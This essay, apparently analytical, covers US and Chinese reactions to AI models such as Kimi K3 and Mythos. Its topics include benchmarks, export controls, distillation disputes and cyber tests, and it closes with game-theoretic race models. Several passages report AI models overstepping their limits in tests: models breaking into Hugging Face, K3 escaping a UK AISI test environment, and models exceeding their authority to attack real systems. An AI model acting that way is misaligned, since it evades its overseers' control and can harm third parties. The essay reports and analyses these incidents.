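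K3's scores measure how good K3 is, so they can't show that American rules slowed anyone down. The federal order on testing was six weeks old when K3 came out. Government restrictions had kept Fable 5 off the market for less than three weeks and delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 by about two. Delays like these make the American lead look shorter, because public rankings include only released models. scaling01 suspected that American companies were holding back their strongest models partly because of legal uncertainty. If so, Sacks was right that rules affected the rankings, but America's real lead was longer than it looked in them.

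Over the weekend, Sacks also blamed the companies' safeguards, writing that "woke lobotomized models are the enemy of American competitiveness". *What will the White House do about China's new open weight AI* (Nusca, 2026) describes a quarrel in which a senior defence official insulted an OpenAI executive for disputing Sacks's criticisms. Moonshot's own notes lend Sacks limited support. On its in-house coding test, which includes security tasks, Fable 5 fell back or refused on 14 of 80 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10. Safeguards can therefore lower a model's score in a ranking, but many of the blocked tasks may have been ones they were meant to block.

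TNW's *Trump’s AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows how you lose the AI* reports several other interpretations of the same result. The investor Vinod Khosla agreed with Sacks and added that immigration policy was scaring away talent. Gary Marcus wanted Congress to investigate, and pointed to a forecast that American cloud companies would spend about $1 trillion in 2027, roughly eight times as much as China. Gavin Baker, an investment manager, thought K3 was bad for OpenAI and Anthropic but good for businesses that supply them or build on AI models.

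### The case for tighter export controls

Supporters of limits on chip exports saw a different problem. Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Lutnick on 29 July that progress in Chinese models "highlights alarming gaps". His letter, published by his office as *Cotton to Lutnick* (2026), asked for strict controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, a ban on federal contractors using Chinese models, and support for American open-weight models. Cotton was more worried about who had the most users than about who had the best model, and he cited an estimate that nearly 80% of American startups build on Chinese models.

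Other analysts thought K3 showed the limits of chip controls, according to Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026). Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, had said earlier in the year that a shortage of computing power forced the company to focus on research and efficiency. On this account, the controls made Moonshot more inventive but did not stop it.

The two sides disagreed partly about which chips Moonshot used, and no benchmark measures that. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, probably for training. If K3 depended on those chips, its success is evidence that export controls were weakly enforced. If Moonshot trained it on permitted or older chips, it is better evidence that the controls do less than their supporters hope.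 The Commerce Department was investigating, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026).

Some of the proposals targeted American users of Chinese models. On the day of Kratsios's statement, 179 startups asked the administration not to ban or tightly restrict foreign open-weight models, calling such limits "a tax on intelligence". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also defended the use of Chinese models. Both had a commercial interest, since startups want cheap models and Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them.

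### The cyber test of 23 July

A week after the launch, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test of K3's hacking ability. They used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The model first has to crash V8, then gain access to its memory, then redirect what it does, and finally achieve arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

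| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher than K3 |
| Full code execution | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed on a simulated network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 got its 32% entirely from the earlier stages and failed the last stage on all 41 tasks. It might still be able to complete that stage, but a high success rate is unlikely. If it had more than about a 9% chance on each task, it would rarely fail all 41. Even 9% is far below the 49% average of the best American models.

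The network was The Last Ones, which UK AISI had also used to test Mythos Preview. K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, from February, and 22 for Mythos Preview, from April. This suggests a lag of three to five months on this task if the conditions were comparable. K3 also completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts, so the testers concluded that it too could attack small, weakly defended business systems.

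UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary. K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, and all of that benchmark's tasks concern one piece of software, V8. A model could be poor at attacking V8 but better at other tasks, such as finding mistakes in a company's network setup. The testers said the way Moonshot hosted the model had limited which tests they could run.

The evaluators also disabled the American models' safeguards. This is the right comparison for a government that wants to know which country can build the better hacking tool, but it is less useful for judging what an ordinary criminal can do. The public versions of the American models would refuse many of these tasks, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. K3, though weaker, could therefore be more useful to someone without special access.

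Lutnick welcomed the report as showing that America still led in frontier AI. He and Axios could both be right about the results they cited, because those results concerned different abilities. The government assessment tested only cyber abilities, which Moonshot's 35 benchmarks didn't cover. K3 could build a web page that people preferred to Fable 5's and still fail to take over a browser. Lutnick and Axios both overreached when they generalized from one ability to AI as a whole. Lutnick also left out K3's successful network attack, its lead in hacking over the previous best open-weight model, and the imminent release of its weights.

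According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, K3 had dropped from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis by mid-September as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models. K3 itself had not become worse. Readers would have thought China had nearly caught up if they checked the ranking only in July, but might have dismissed K3 as uncompetitive if they checked only in September.

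### The distillation dispute

Officials also argued that K3 owed some of its ability to American models. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was examining whether Chinese models relied on stolen technology, and threatened sanctions. The next day Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 by building a platform that switched between "multiple methods of access to avoid detection". CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* notes that he didn't explain how the government knew this.

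Distillation is common and often legitimate, as Kratsios said. American companies have also learned from Chinese models; Thinking Machines, for example, used outputs from Kimi K2.5 to train its Inkling model. The administration objected to large-scale secret copying, through fraudulent accounts or in breach of a company's terms. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests that this distinction could let Washington act against particular Chinese companies without restricting open-weight models in general.

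Moonshot employee Randy Xian responded to the US claims of IP theft by noting that Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. His dates omit the three days in June when Fable 5 was available before the government forced it offline. Including those, customers had about 18 days with it before K3's launch. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several researchers also called the accusations political or reckless and argued that a model's output isn't protected by copyright.

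Eighteen days is still far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but it doesn't rule out a smaller role for Fable 5. Florian Brand, an engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, told Ji and Pedone that distillation takes place during a small part of training. Brand meant this as a reason to worry less about distillation, but it also means Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers to refine a nearly finished model. The timing is strong evidence that K3 isn't mostly a copy of Fable 5, but only weak evidence that Moonshot didn't use Fable 5 at all.

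Moonshot could also have used older models. In February, Anthropic had accused the company of using fraudulent accounts to generate more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. After K3's launch, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that the model identified itself as Claude in a notable share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that K3's training data included Claude's outputs, but it doesn't show which Claude model produced them, whether Moonshot collected them deliberately or picked them up from the internet, or how much they improved K3.

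China's government denied the charge in July and again in September. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* said the accusations lacked evidence and legal support, and pointed to the short interval between the American and Chinese releases. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The complaint of a double standard is fair if those companies did what Moonshot is accused of, but using an openly published model differs from getting around an access ban.

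On 8 September, the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities". It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a Chinese ministry rejected the advisory the next day and promised countermeasures if Washington acted on it. The state-run Global Times, which published the article, said the advisory contained no evidence. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that the allegations remained contested.

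Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their users' requests to Claude. If that happened with test questions, a score obtained through either company's own service could partly reflect Claude's performance. Testers can avoid the problem by running the published weights themselves.

A benchmark gives the same score to a model that learned a skill from a rival's outputs and one that learned it independently, but the difference matters more for forecasts. Cutting off Chinese developers' access to American models should make their lag grow if they depend heavily on those models, and should make little difference otherwise. In April, Kratsios argued that copied models cannot match the full abilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). K3's weak cyber results and strong coding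 results would be consistent with that argument, but also with a company having trained harder on coding.

### Did the result change anyone's policy?

A natural suspicion is that readers took from K3 whatever policy they already favoured. Checking it requires knowing what they wanted before July. For some of the main participants, there is a record:

| Reader | Before K3 | After K3 |
|---|---|---|
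| David Sacks | January 2026: too much pessimism could lose America the race | 17 July: prior approval is how to lose; by 24 July: light regulation is working |
| Michael Kratsios | April 2026: Chinese companies copy American models on an industrial scale | 22 July: Moonshot copied Fable 5 |
| John Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee | June 2026: enforce chip controls strictly | August: loopholes still undermine chip controls |
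| Anthropic | February 2026: Moonshot and others copy Claude illicitly | July: illicit distillation is theft and espionage |

The January statement comes from Bove's *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (2026). Moolenaar's two positions come from *Moolenaar* (2026) and a later letter, both published by the House Select Committee on China. On the day K3 came out, FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious* (2026) argued against selling advanced chips to China and did not rely on K3 to do so.

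Sacks's reactions come closest to a test, because he responded to both the good and the bad news about K3. On 17 July he took its high scores as evidence of the danger of regulation. By 24 July, after the cyber results, he wrote that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop" and that Trump's light-touch approach was working. Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, accepted CAISI's findings but objected to Sacks using them to argue for minimal regulation.

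Probability theory limits what a person can learn from a result like this. Let H be the claim that lighter regulation helps America stay ahead, and E the event that a Chinese model matches the frontier. Then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

where P(H | E) is the probability of H after learning that E happened. Suppose someone gives H a 60% chance and thinks E is as likely as not. If a Chinese success would raise their confidence in H to 70%, a Chinese failure has to lower it to 50%, because the two must average 60%. Nobody can consistently count both outcomes as support for the same claim.

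Sacks could reasonably argue that America leads because its rules are light, and that it will lose the lead if they become heavy. In a statement to Axios on 17 July, he had already predicted that America would win if it kept to Trump's approach. These views are consistent, but they fit a strong K3 and a weak K3 equally well, so we can't tell from either result whether he is right.

Keeping the same position after K3 doesn't prove bias either. Someone who already expected China to catch up would have learned little from the model. Moolenaar could reasonably think that a strong Chinese model made chip controls more urgent. He would have had reason to change his mind only if K3 had shown that the controls don't work, and nobody could determine that from the public evidence without knowing which chips Moonshot used.

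The table also includes only people with established positions who spoke publicly, so it would omit an official who quietly changed their mind. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), for example, wrote to Lutnick in August that K3 made it urgent to give CAISI a permanent director and resume publishing tests of Chinese censorship. Without knowing his earlier views on CAISI, we can't tell from the letter whether K3 persuaded him or only gave him a new argument.

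K3's effect on government policy is just as hard to isolate. Bessent's threat of sanctions and Kratsios's accusation came within a week of the launch, so K3 probably affected their timing. But two House committees had opened an investigation into Chinese distillation in April, and the administration had already considered trade restrictions on Chinese AI laboratories. Without K3, it might have taken the same steps later, or after another Chinese release.

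An experiment could separate the effects of the result and of prior opinion. Researchers could ask congressional staff which policies they support, then show a random half of them K3's Arena ranking and the other half its cyber results, and ask again. If both groups kept their original views but cited the new evidence for them, that would support the suspicion that staff fit results to opinions they already hold. If the Arena group moved towards one policy and the cyber group towards another, the choice of which test to publicise would matter a great deal.

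## How Beijing reads American results

Chinese readers had to judge Claude Mythos Preview from Anthropic's documents and British test results, whereas American and British testers could run Kimi K3 themselves before judging it. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, none of them Chinese. Most of the early Chinese reactions available in English accepted that the model was strong and argued about why Anthropic was withholding it. By September, China's minister of state security was publicly calling Mythos a danger to the country's critical infrastructure.

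### Companies, commentators and security researchers

*Claude Mythos: China Reacts*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, collects translated reactions from the days after the announcement. Its editors found grudging respect and little open doubt about Anthropic's claims. Chinese programmers already liked Anthropic's coding tools, but the respect is still surprising because the company does not officially serve China and Dario Amodei's support for chip controls has helped earn Claude the nickname "anti-China AI". Because the editors chose the pieces, the collection is better evidence of which reactions existed than of how common each was. They also drafted the translations with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 before correcting them.

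A pseudonymous writer for the technology outlet GeekPark defended Anthropic's decision, arguing that defenders would act only if they knew about the threat, but that releasing the model could set off a chain of attacks. An anonymous security researcher told another outlet, X.PIN, that if Anthropic's technical account was true, half the people in internet security might as well jump into a river. The researcher later called this an exaggeration and said the published flaws would not let anyone empty a user's Alipay account. The researcher was more worried that people without any skill might soon be able to carry out serious attacks, and so thought it made sense to give large companies a head start.

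Others looked at the business side. Cyber Zen Heart, a popular technology account, noticed that Anthropic had created a new price tier above Opus, previously its most expensive line. It read the "too strong to make public" story as partly real caution and partly a way to establish pricing power. Founder Park, which writes for entrepreneurs, joked that the programme was like collecting protection money. It went on to predict that if American companies stopped selling their best models, weaker developers could no longer copy those models or even learn how they solve problems. The prediction has only partly come true. Anthropic put the safeguarded Fable 5 on general sale in June, but it and OpenAI still keep stronger models in-house.

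China-based analysts at the consultancy IDC were the most worried. Chinese banks, hospitals, energy companies and government offices use much of the same open-source software in which Mythos had found serious flaws. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive programme, could use the model to find and repair those flaws, while Chinese security companies would have to search without it.

Suppose a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in a common database on 1 May, the database's developers publish a fix on 15 June, and a Chinese hospital installs it on 15 July. The partner can protect its own systems in early May, but the hospital stays exposed for two and a half months. The last month may be the most dangerous, because attackers can study the published fix to find the flaw. Anyone can download a fix for open-source software once it is public, so IDC's analysts overstated the problem when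 they wrote that Chinese companies cannot get the repair information at all. Exclusion from Glasswing matters more for software used only in China, which Glasswing partners have little reason to check.

Chinese companies soon offered substitutes. In June the security company 360 launched a tool for finding software flaws and claimed it was comparable to Mythos. Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, said that tools able to change cyberwarfare could not be left to the United States alone, according to United Daily News' *大陸AI資安能力追上Anthropic 白宮監管反助低價模型崛起*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. 360 had a commercial interest in the comparison with Mythos, but the American security company Semgrep found that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, could match Mythos at finding flaws when given further instructions. However, GLM-5.2 was well behind the best American models on the later stages of an attack that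 ExploitBench measures.

### The request in Singapore

In April, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, held a private meeting in Singapore, much of it about domestic AI regulation. On the sidelines, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff to give Beijing access to Mythos, and they refused. This account comes from La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*, a Spanish version of a New York Times report that relied on people briefed on the conversations.

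American officials were almost certain that the Chinese government had approved and directed the request. Some took the request as a sign that Beijing would try every available route to the model. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for China's embassy in Washington, said he was not familiar with the exchange. Governments often use informal meetings to make requests they can later disown, so Liu would have given the same answer whether or not Beijing had sent the representative.

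Chinese officials argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were wrong to control their models so tightly, because China needed them to find flaws in its own critical infrastructure. A later incident lends this argument some support. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 because more restricted American models proved less useful, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). But a model that finds flaws in a Chinese power station's software also finds them in every other power station that uses the same software, and Anthropic would have had little way to check what China did with those flaws.

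### A warning to one reader and a threat to another

Anthropic said it was withholding Mythos because a public release could cause a cybersecurity crisis. China's exclusion dates from 2025, when Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies, citing American national security. Amodei has called the Chinese Communist Party "the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments.

The US government's June order went further and barred all foreigners, which Anthropic attributed to the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026). Fortune (2026) also relayed a report that the government suspected Chinese access to Mythos. The original reporters could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

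A reader in Beijing could accept every fact in the April announcement and still draw a different conclusion from Anthropic's:

| What Anthropic announced | Read as a safety warning | Read as a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos finds unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser | Everyone should repair their software quickly | Chinese computers have the same flaws |
| The public cannot use it | Criminals will have to wait | Chinese defenders will have to wait too |
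| The US government and more than 40 organisations can use it | Defenders get a head start | A rival government has the tool first |

Both conclusions can be right, because finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. Readers also could not tell from the announcement how the US government would use its access. Former American officials told The New York Times that current officials hoped to use the new model to get into sensitive Chinese networks, and hoped to keep advanced chips from China long enough to do so. A Chinese official who read that could reasonably see Mythos as a weapon.

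Anthropic's refusal in Singapore was weak evidence about its motives. Suppose a Chinese official thought it equally likely that the company wanted only to prevent misuse and that it wanted to preserve an American advantage. A company seeking an advantage would certainly refuse, but one worried only about misuse would probably refuse a rival state too, say nine times out of ten. The refusal should therefore raise the official's estimate that Anthropic was seeking an advantage only from 50% to 53%. The refusal did change China's position, because Chinese engineers could have used the model to repair their own systems, but without access they could only prepare for someone else to use it.

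### How the government responded

Specialists disagreed about how seriously the Chinese bureaucracy took Mythos. Matt Sheehan, who had organised the Singapore meeting for Carnegie, described the disagreement in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* in May. Some people who dealt with Chinese agencies told him that officials played the model down as one more hacking tool. Others said officials were shaken and eager to talk. Both accounts could be accurate, since Sheehan's contacts dealt with different agencies. His own guess, which he said was not based on inside information, was that Washington rather than Beijing was pushing to put AI safety on that month's summit agenda.

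In August, Bloomberg reported that officials in Beijing saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. The report, which The Business Times ran as *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said officials were drawing up responses, such as sanctioning American AI companies or adding them to a restricted-entity list, in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened after Kimi K3. Beijing was not preparing immediate action against Anthropic, and sanctions would have done the company little harm because it does no business in China.

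Wu Xinbo, director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University, told Bloomberg he was also concerned that American AI companies could collect customers' data and share it with the US government or military. That concern doesn't depend on how well Mythos did on hacking tests. Wu was the only Chinese scholar Bloomberg quoted, so its report can't show how widely others shared his view.

The clearest official statement came on 13 September from the minister of state security, Chen Yixin. In an article for a government publication, he named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible dangers to the computer systems behind China's essential services, according to The Straits Times. His article confirms the concern that Bloomberg's unnamed sources had described, but it doesn't show that the whole government was equally concerned, because a security minister's job is to look for threats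 and his ministry benefits when others take them seriously.

While objecting to American restrictions, Chinese officials were considering similar ones. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reported in July that officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss limiting access to advanced Chinese models. In August, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, proposed that access to future models depend on how powerful and risky they are, a rationale Anthropic could also have given for Project Glasswing. The account often signals official thinking, but the proposal is not yet policy.

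### Slowing down as a way to contain China

Yuyuantantian was much less friendly to American safety proposals. On 30 August it accused Washington of trying to make its own safety boundaries "the default rules for the entire world", according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). It wanted proof before any substantive talks that American companies followed the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. It also wanted all participants to decide together which dangers were real security threats and which were ordinary competition.

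In September Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. The state-run Global Times asked several Chinese experts about his call, and Russia's Sputnik reprinted the article as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade saw the talk of runaway AI as an excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. The article cited the 2.7% gap in Stanford's AI Index as evidence that these companies had reason to be anxious.

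These critics could point to Amodei's own essay, which combined the slowdown with tighter chip controls and a crackdown on Chinese distillation. He called China's possible refusal to slow down the "toughest dilemma" in his plan. A six-month pause by both countries would preserve the American lead, but an American pause alone would let China catch up. A Chinese reader could therefore agree that AI is dangerous and still object to the terms.

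The experts' broader theory is harder to test. They said that calls to slow down and refusals to slow down both served to contain China. If so, neither is evidence of containment, because the theory fits whatever Americans do. Ma also made a testable prediction, that no company would really slow down. Anthropic later delayed its next training run by six weeks, which counts against his prediction, although six weeks is short compared with most estimates of the American lead.

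Readers inside China also got a plainer account of the American warnings. On 10 September the website Guangming Online carried a Global Times report that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The report's opening, as translated in Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, describes their concerns without accusing them of plotting against China. One pair of articles isn't enough to show that the newspaper tells Chinese and English readers different things, but it is a reason not to treat its English commentary as a record of what Chinese officials believe.

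### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay written under the name Qing Yuan. The essay says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, a model could develop goals that humans did not expect and even threaten human survival. It doesn't say which models showed these signs, or in which tests.

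Qing Yuan nevertheless rejects much of the American approach, criticising "certain countries" for imposing export controls and for making rules in exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. Qing Yuan recommends monitoring, early warning, emergency response and international cooperation that starts in less sensitive areas such as disaster relief, but never proposes slowing AI development. A reader in Washington could mistake the essay's warning for a sign that Beijing was ready for a pause, or focus only on its criticism and miss how far the two sides agree about the danger.

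On 27 November Qiushi's website republished the first part of the essay, which includes the warning but not the passage on export controls. The omission made the warning more prominent, but it may have been ordinary editing, since the page links to the full text.

China's fear of losing control of AI predates Mythos. A framework issued under the country's cyberspace regulator in September 2024 said that future AI might copy itself and seek power. The 2025 edition added preventing loss of control as a principle, and in July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". The essay therefore reflects an existing fear, though American test results may have made it more urgent.

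Two weeks after the party's own journal warned about human survival, other state media still presented such fears as an American problem. At the end of November, Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* mocked a New York Times opinion piece that expected China to panic about AI as well. Global Times described Chinese discussion as clear-eyed and American discussion as overheated.

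### Three readings of the Hugging Face break-in

Chinese writers also drew different lessons from OpenAI's account of the July break-in. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, 2026), a commentary on Qiushi's website, described the incident much as OpenAI had, including that the testers had lowered the models' safety restrictions. Zhong compared the models to an exam candidate who leaves the room to search the teacher's desk for the answers. But Zhong presented the incident as an example of what happens when a country leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety.

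One incident is weak evidence for that claim, especially because OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Critics can't cite similar accidents that companies keep secret. The following month, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the controls of a UK AISI test environment, so the problem was not limited to companies under American rules.

Zhang Hongjiang, a visiting professor at Tsinghua University, called the break-in "quite shocking" but treated it as a problem for everyone. At a forum in September he urged people to give up zero-sum thinking, according to Lianhe Zaobao, a Singaporean newspaper. He thought an American proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI accidents could prevent misjudgements, though nobody had yet worked out how serious an accident would have to be to require notification.

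Hu Naying, an official at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, gave the most careful reading. In October, Hu wrote for the state news agency Xinhua that such incidents did not prove that AI was generally out of control. Hu added that some tests were run without safeguards that the public versions have, so their results did not directly describe the risk in everyday use. UK AISI and Anthropic give similar cautions about their own results.

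### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese organisations publish scores for American models, mostly on general benchmarks. SuperCLUE, one of the best known, ranked 19 models in November 2026 on programming, mathematical reasoning, handling long documents, following instructions and avoiding invented facts. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 73.62 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 71.76, according to Kuai Keji's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲*. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 61.46.

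Kuai Keji had reported a similar order around June, when four American models took the first four places among 21 and three Chinese models were nearly tied for fifth. That round used 492 questions and a different set of tasks, so the two results don't show whether the gap grew. But a Chinese tester was willing to publish results in which American models win, which makes the American lead harder to dismiss as a product of American tests, though the scores don't measure that lead in months.

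Chinese authors can also find results that point the other way. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, argued that the gap was still closing and cited a score of 84.5 for GLM-5.3 on part of the cyber benchmark CyberGym, ahead of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. Zhou did not say who ran the test. That part of the benchmark tests how well a model reasons about flaws in code it can see, which is easier than breaking into an unfamiliar system. Zhou specified that the lead applied to this one task, but the essay's general conclusion rests on a few such rankings, much as American claims about Kimi K3 did.

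CAICT's work came closest to a government safety test. Hu reported that its researchers had tried to reproduce the overstepping that other laboratories had described, and that some frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under certain test conditions. The article doesn't name the models or give success rates or test details. The models could be American, Chinese or both, so the result can't support a comparison between the two countries.

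None of these publications resembles CAISI's detailed comparisons of Chinese and American models, and no Chinese government test of Mythos appears to be public. The obvious obstacle is access, since CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model but Chinese testers cannot download Mythos. They could pay for the public American models through intermediaries, but publishing the results might reveal how they got access.

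Chinese testing for extreme risks is also less developed. Sheehan said in May that Chinese companies' tests were nowhere near the American level, partly because the companies already spend so much effort complying with government rules. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of 857 models (3.6%) released by nine large Chinese companies since 2021. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) notes that the companies may have run other tests without publishing them. The count also treats each size and version of a model as a separate release, which lowers the percentage for a company that tests only its main model.

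## How beliefs about a rival's capability change risk-taking

Officials and commentators mostly used the results for Kimi K3 and Mythos to argue about policy. A developer or government that feels threatened could also take fewer precautions with its own AI. In mathematical models of this choice, accurate information about rivals makes some races safer and others more dangerous. False information can do more harm. During the "missile gap" of 1957–61, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have well over a hundred long-range missiles ready by mid-1961, but it had only a handful.

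### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to μ. It then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

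A team earns 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team earns 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability μ determines how much recklessness can help a team. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score, which outweighs any possible difference in capability if μ is 0.5. If μ is 5, a weak team usually can't catch a strong one this way.

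Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. With two teams, the winner's safety level depends on what they know about each other:

| What the teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | μ / 2e |
| Only their own capability | x / (1 + e), where x is the winner's capability |
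| Both capabilities | Δ / e, where Δ is the gap between them |

To derive the last formula, suppose the leader chooses safety level s. To make up the gap and win, the other team has to cut its own safety level to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The other team prefers to stay behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the other team a reason to overtake it.

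Disclosing capabilities can raise or lower the risk of disaster, as two pairs of teams show, both with an enmity of 1. In the first pair, the teams' capabilities are 1.6 and 1.4. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner's safety level is 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20%. If both capabilities become public, the teams learn that they are only 0.2 apart, the winner's safety level falls to 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%. In the second pair, the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.2. If they stay secret, the risk is 40%, because the stronger team doesn't know how weak its rival is. Disclosure reduces the risk to zero, because the stronger team can then take every precaution and still win.

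In general, disclosure makes a pair of teams safer if the weaker team's capability is less than x / (1 + e), where x is the leader's capability and e is the enmity between the teams, unless the leader was already taking full precautions. At maximum enmity (e = 1), the weaker team must have less than half the leader's capability.

Nobody knows the gap before the capabilities are public, so a decision to disclose has to rest on the average over all possible pairs. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these average risks of disaster for two teams:

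| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Both are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, because a team that can't tell whether it is weak has less reason to gamble. This is hard to arrange, since a developer can test its own model, so the comparison between the last two columns is more useful. Publishing both teams' capabilities reduces the average risk in the first row, where enmity and the importance of capability are both low, and increases it when capability matters more.

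Adding competitors usually increases the danger. With enmity 1 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 33% to 67% when each team knows only its own capability, and from 42% to 67% when all capabilities are public.

### When the leader can lose

In that model the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the same trade-off but give the weaker side a chance. Their players are two states building a dangerous military technology, and a disaster harms both. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 wins with probability

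P₁ = σ(m(k₁ − k₂))

where σ is the logistic function that CAISI and METR also use. The number m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 57% of the time if m is 3 and 88% of the time if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

State 1 chooses its safety level to maximise its expected payoff,

s₁P₁ + (1 − e)s₂P₂

in which the first term covers its own success and the second its rival's. Extra precautions make success more likely if the state wins but also make winning less likely. The more decisive the race, the more a state loses by being careful.

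Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the model for three situations. If neither state knows any capability, both choose the same safety level. If each knows only its own, stronger states take more precautions, because they expect to win anyway. If both capabilities are public, the gap matters most. Two equally capable states then choose a safety level of 2/(me), or 1 if that is lower. At maximum enmity, solving the equations for other gaps gives these risks:

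| Publicly known gap in capability | m = 3 | m = 6 | m without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 52% | 50% |
| 1 | 12% | 19% | 0% |

Disclosing capabilities can reduce or increase risk-taking, depending on the gap it reveals. If the gap is large, states compete less, since the leader can be careful without much risk of losing its lead and the laggard gains little by being reckless. But states that discover they are close cut precautions to get ahead, and they do so much more when the race is decisive.

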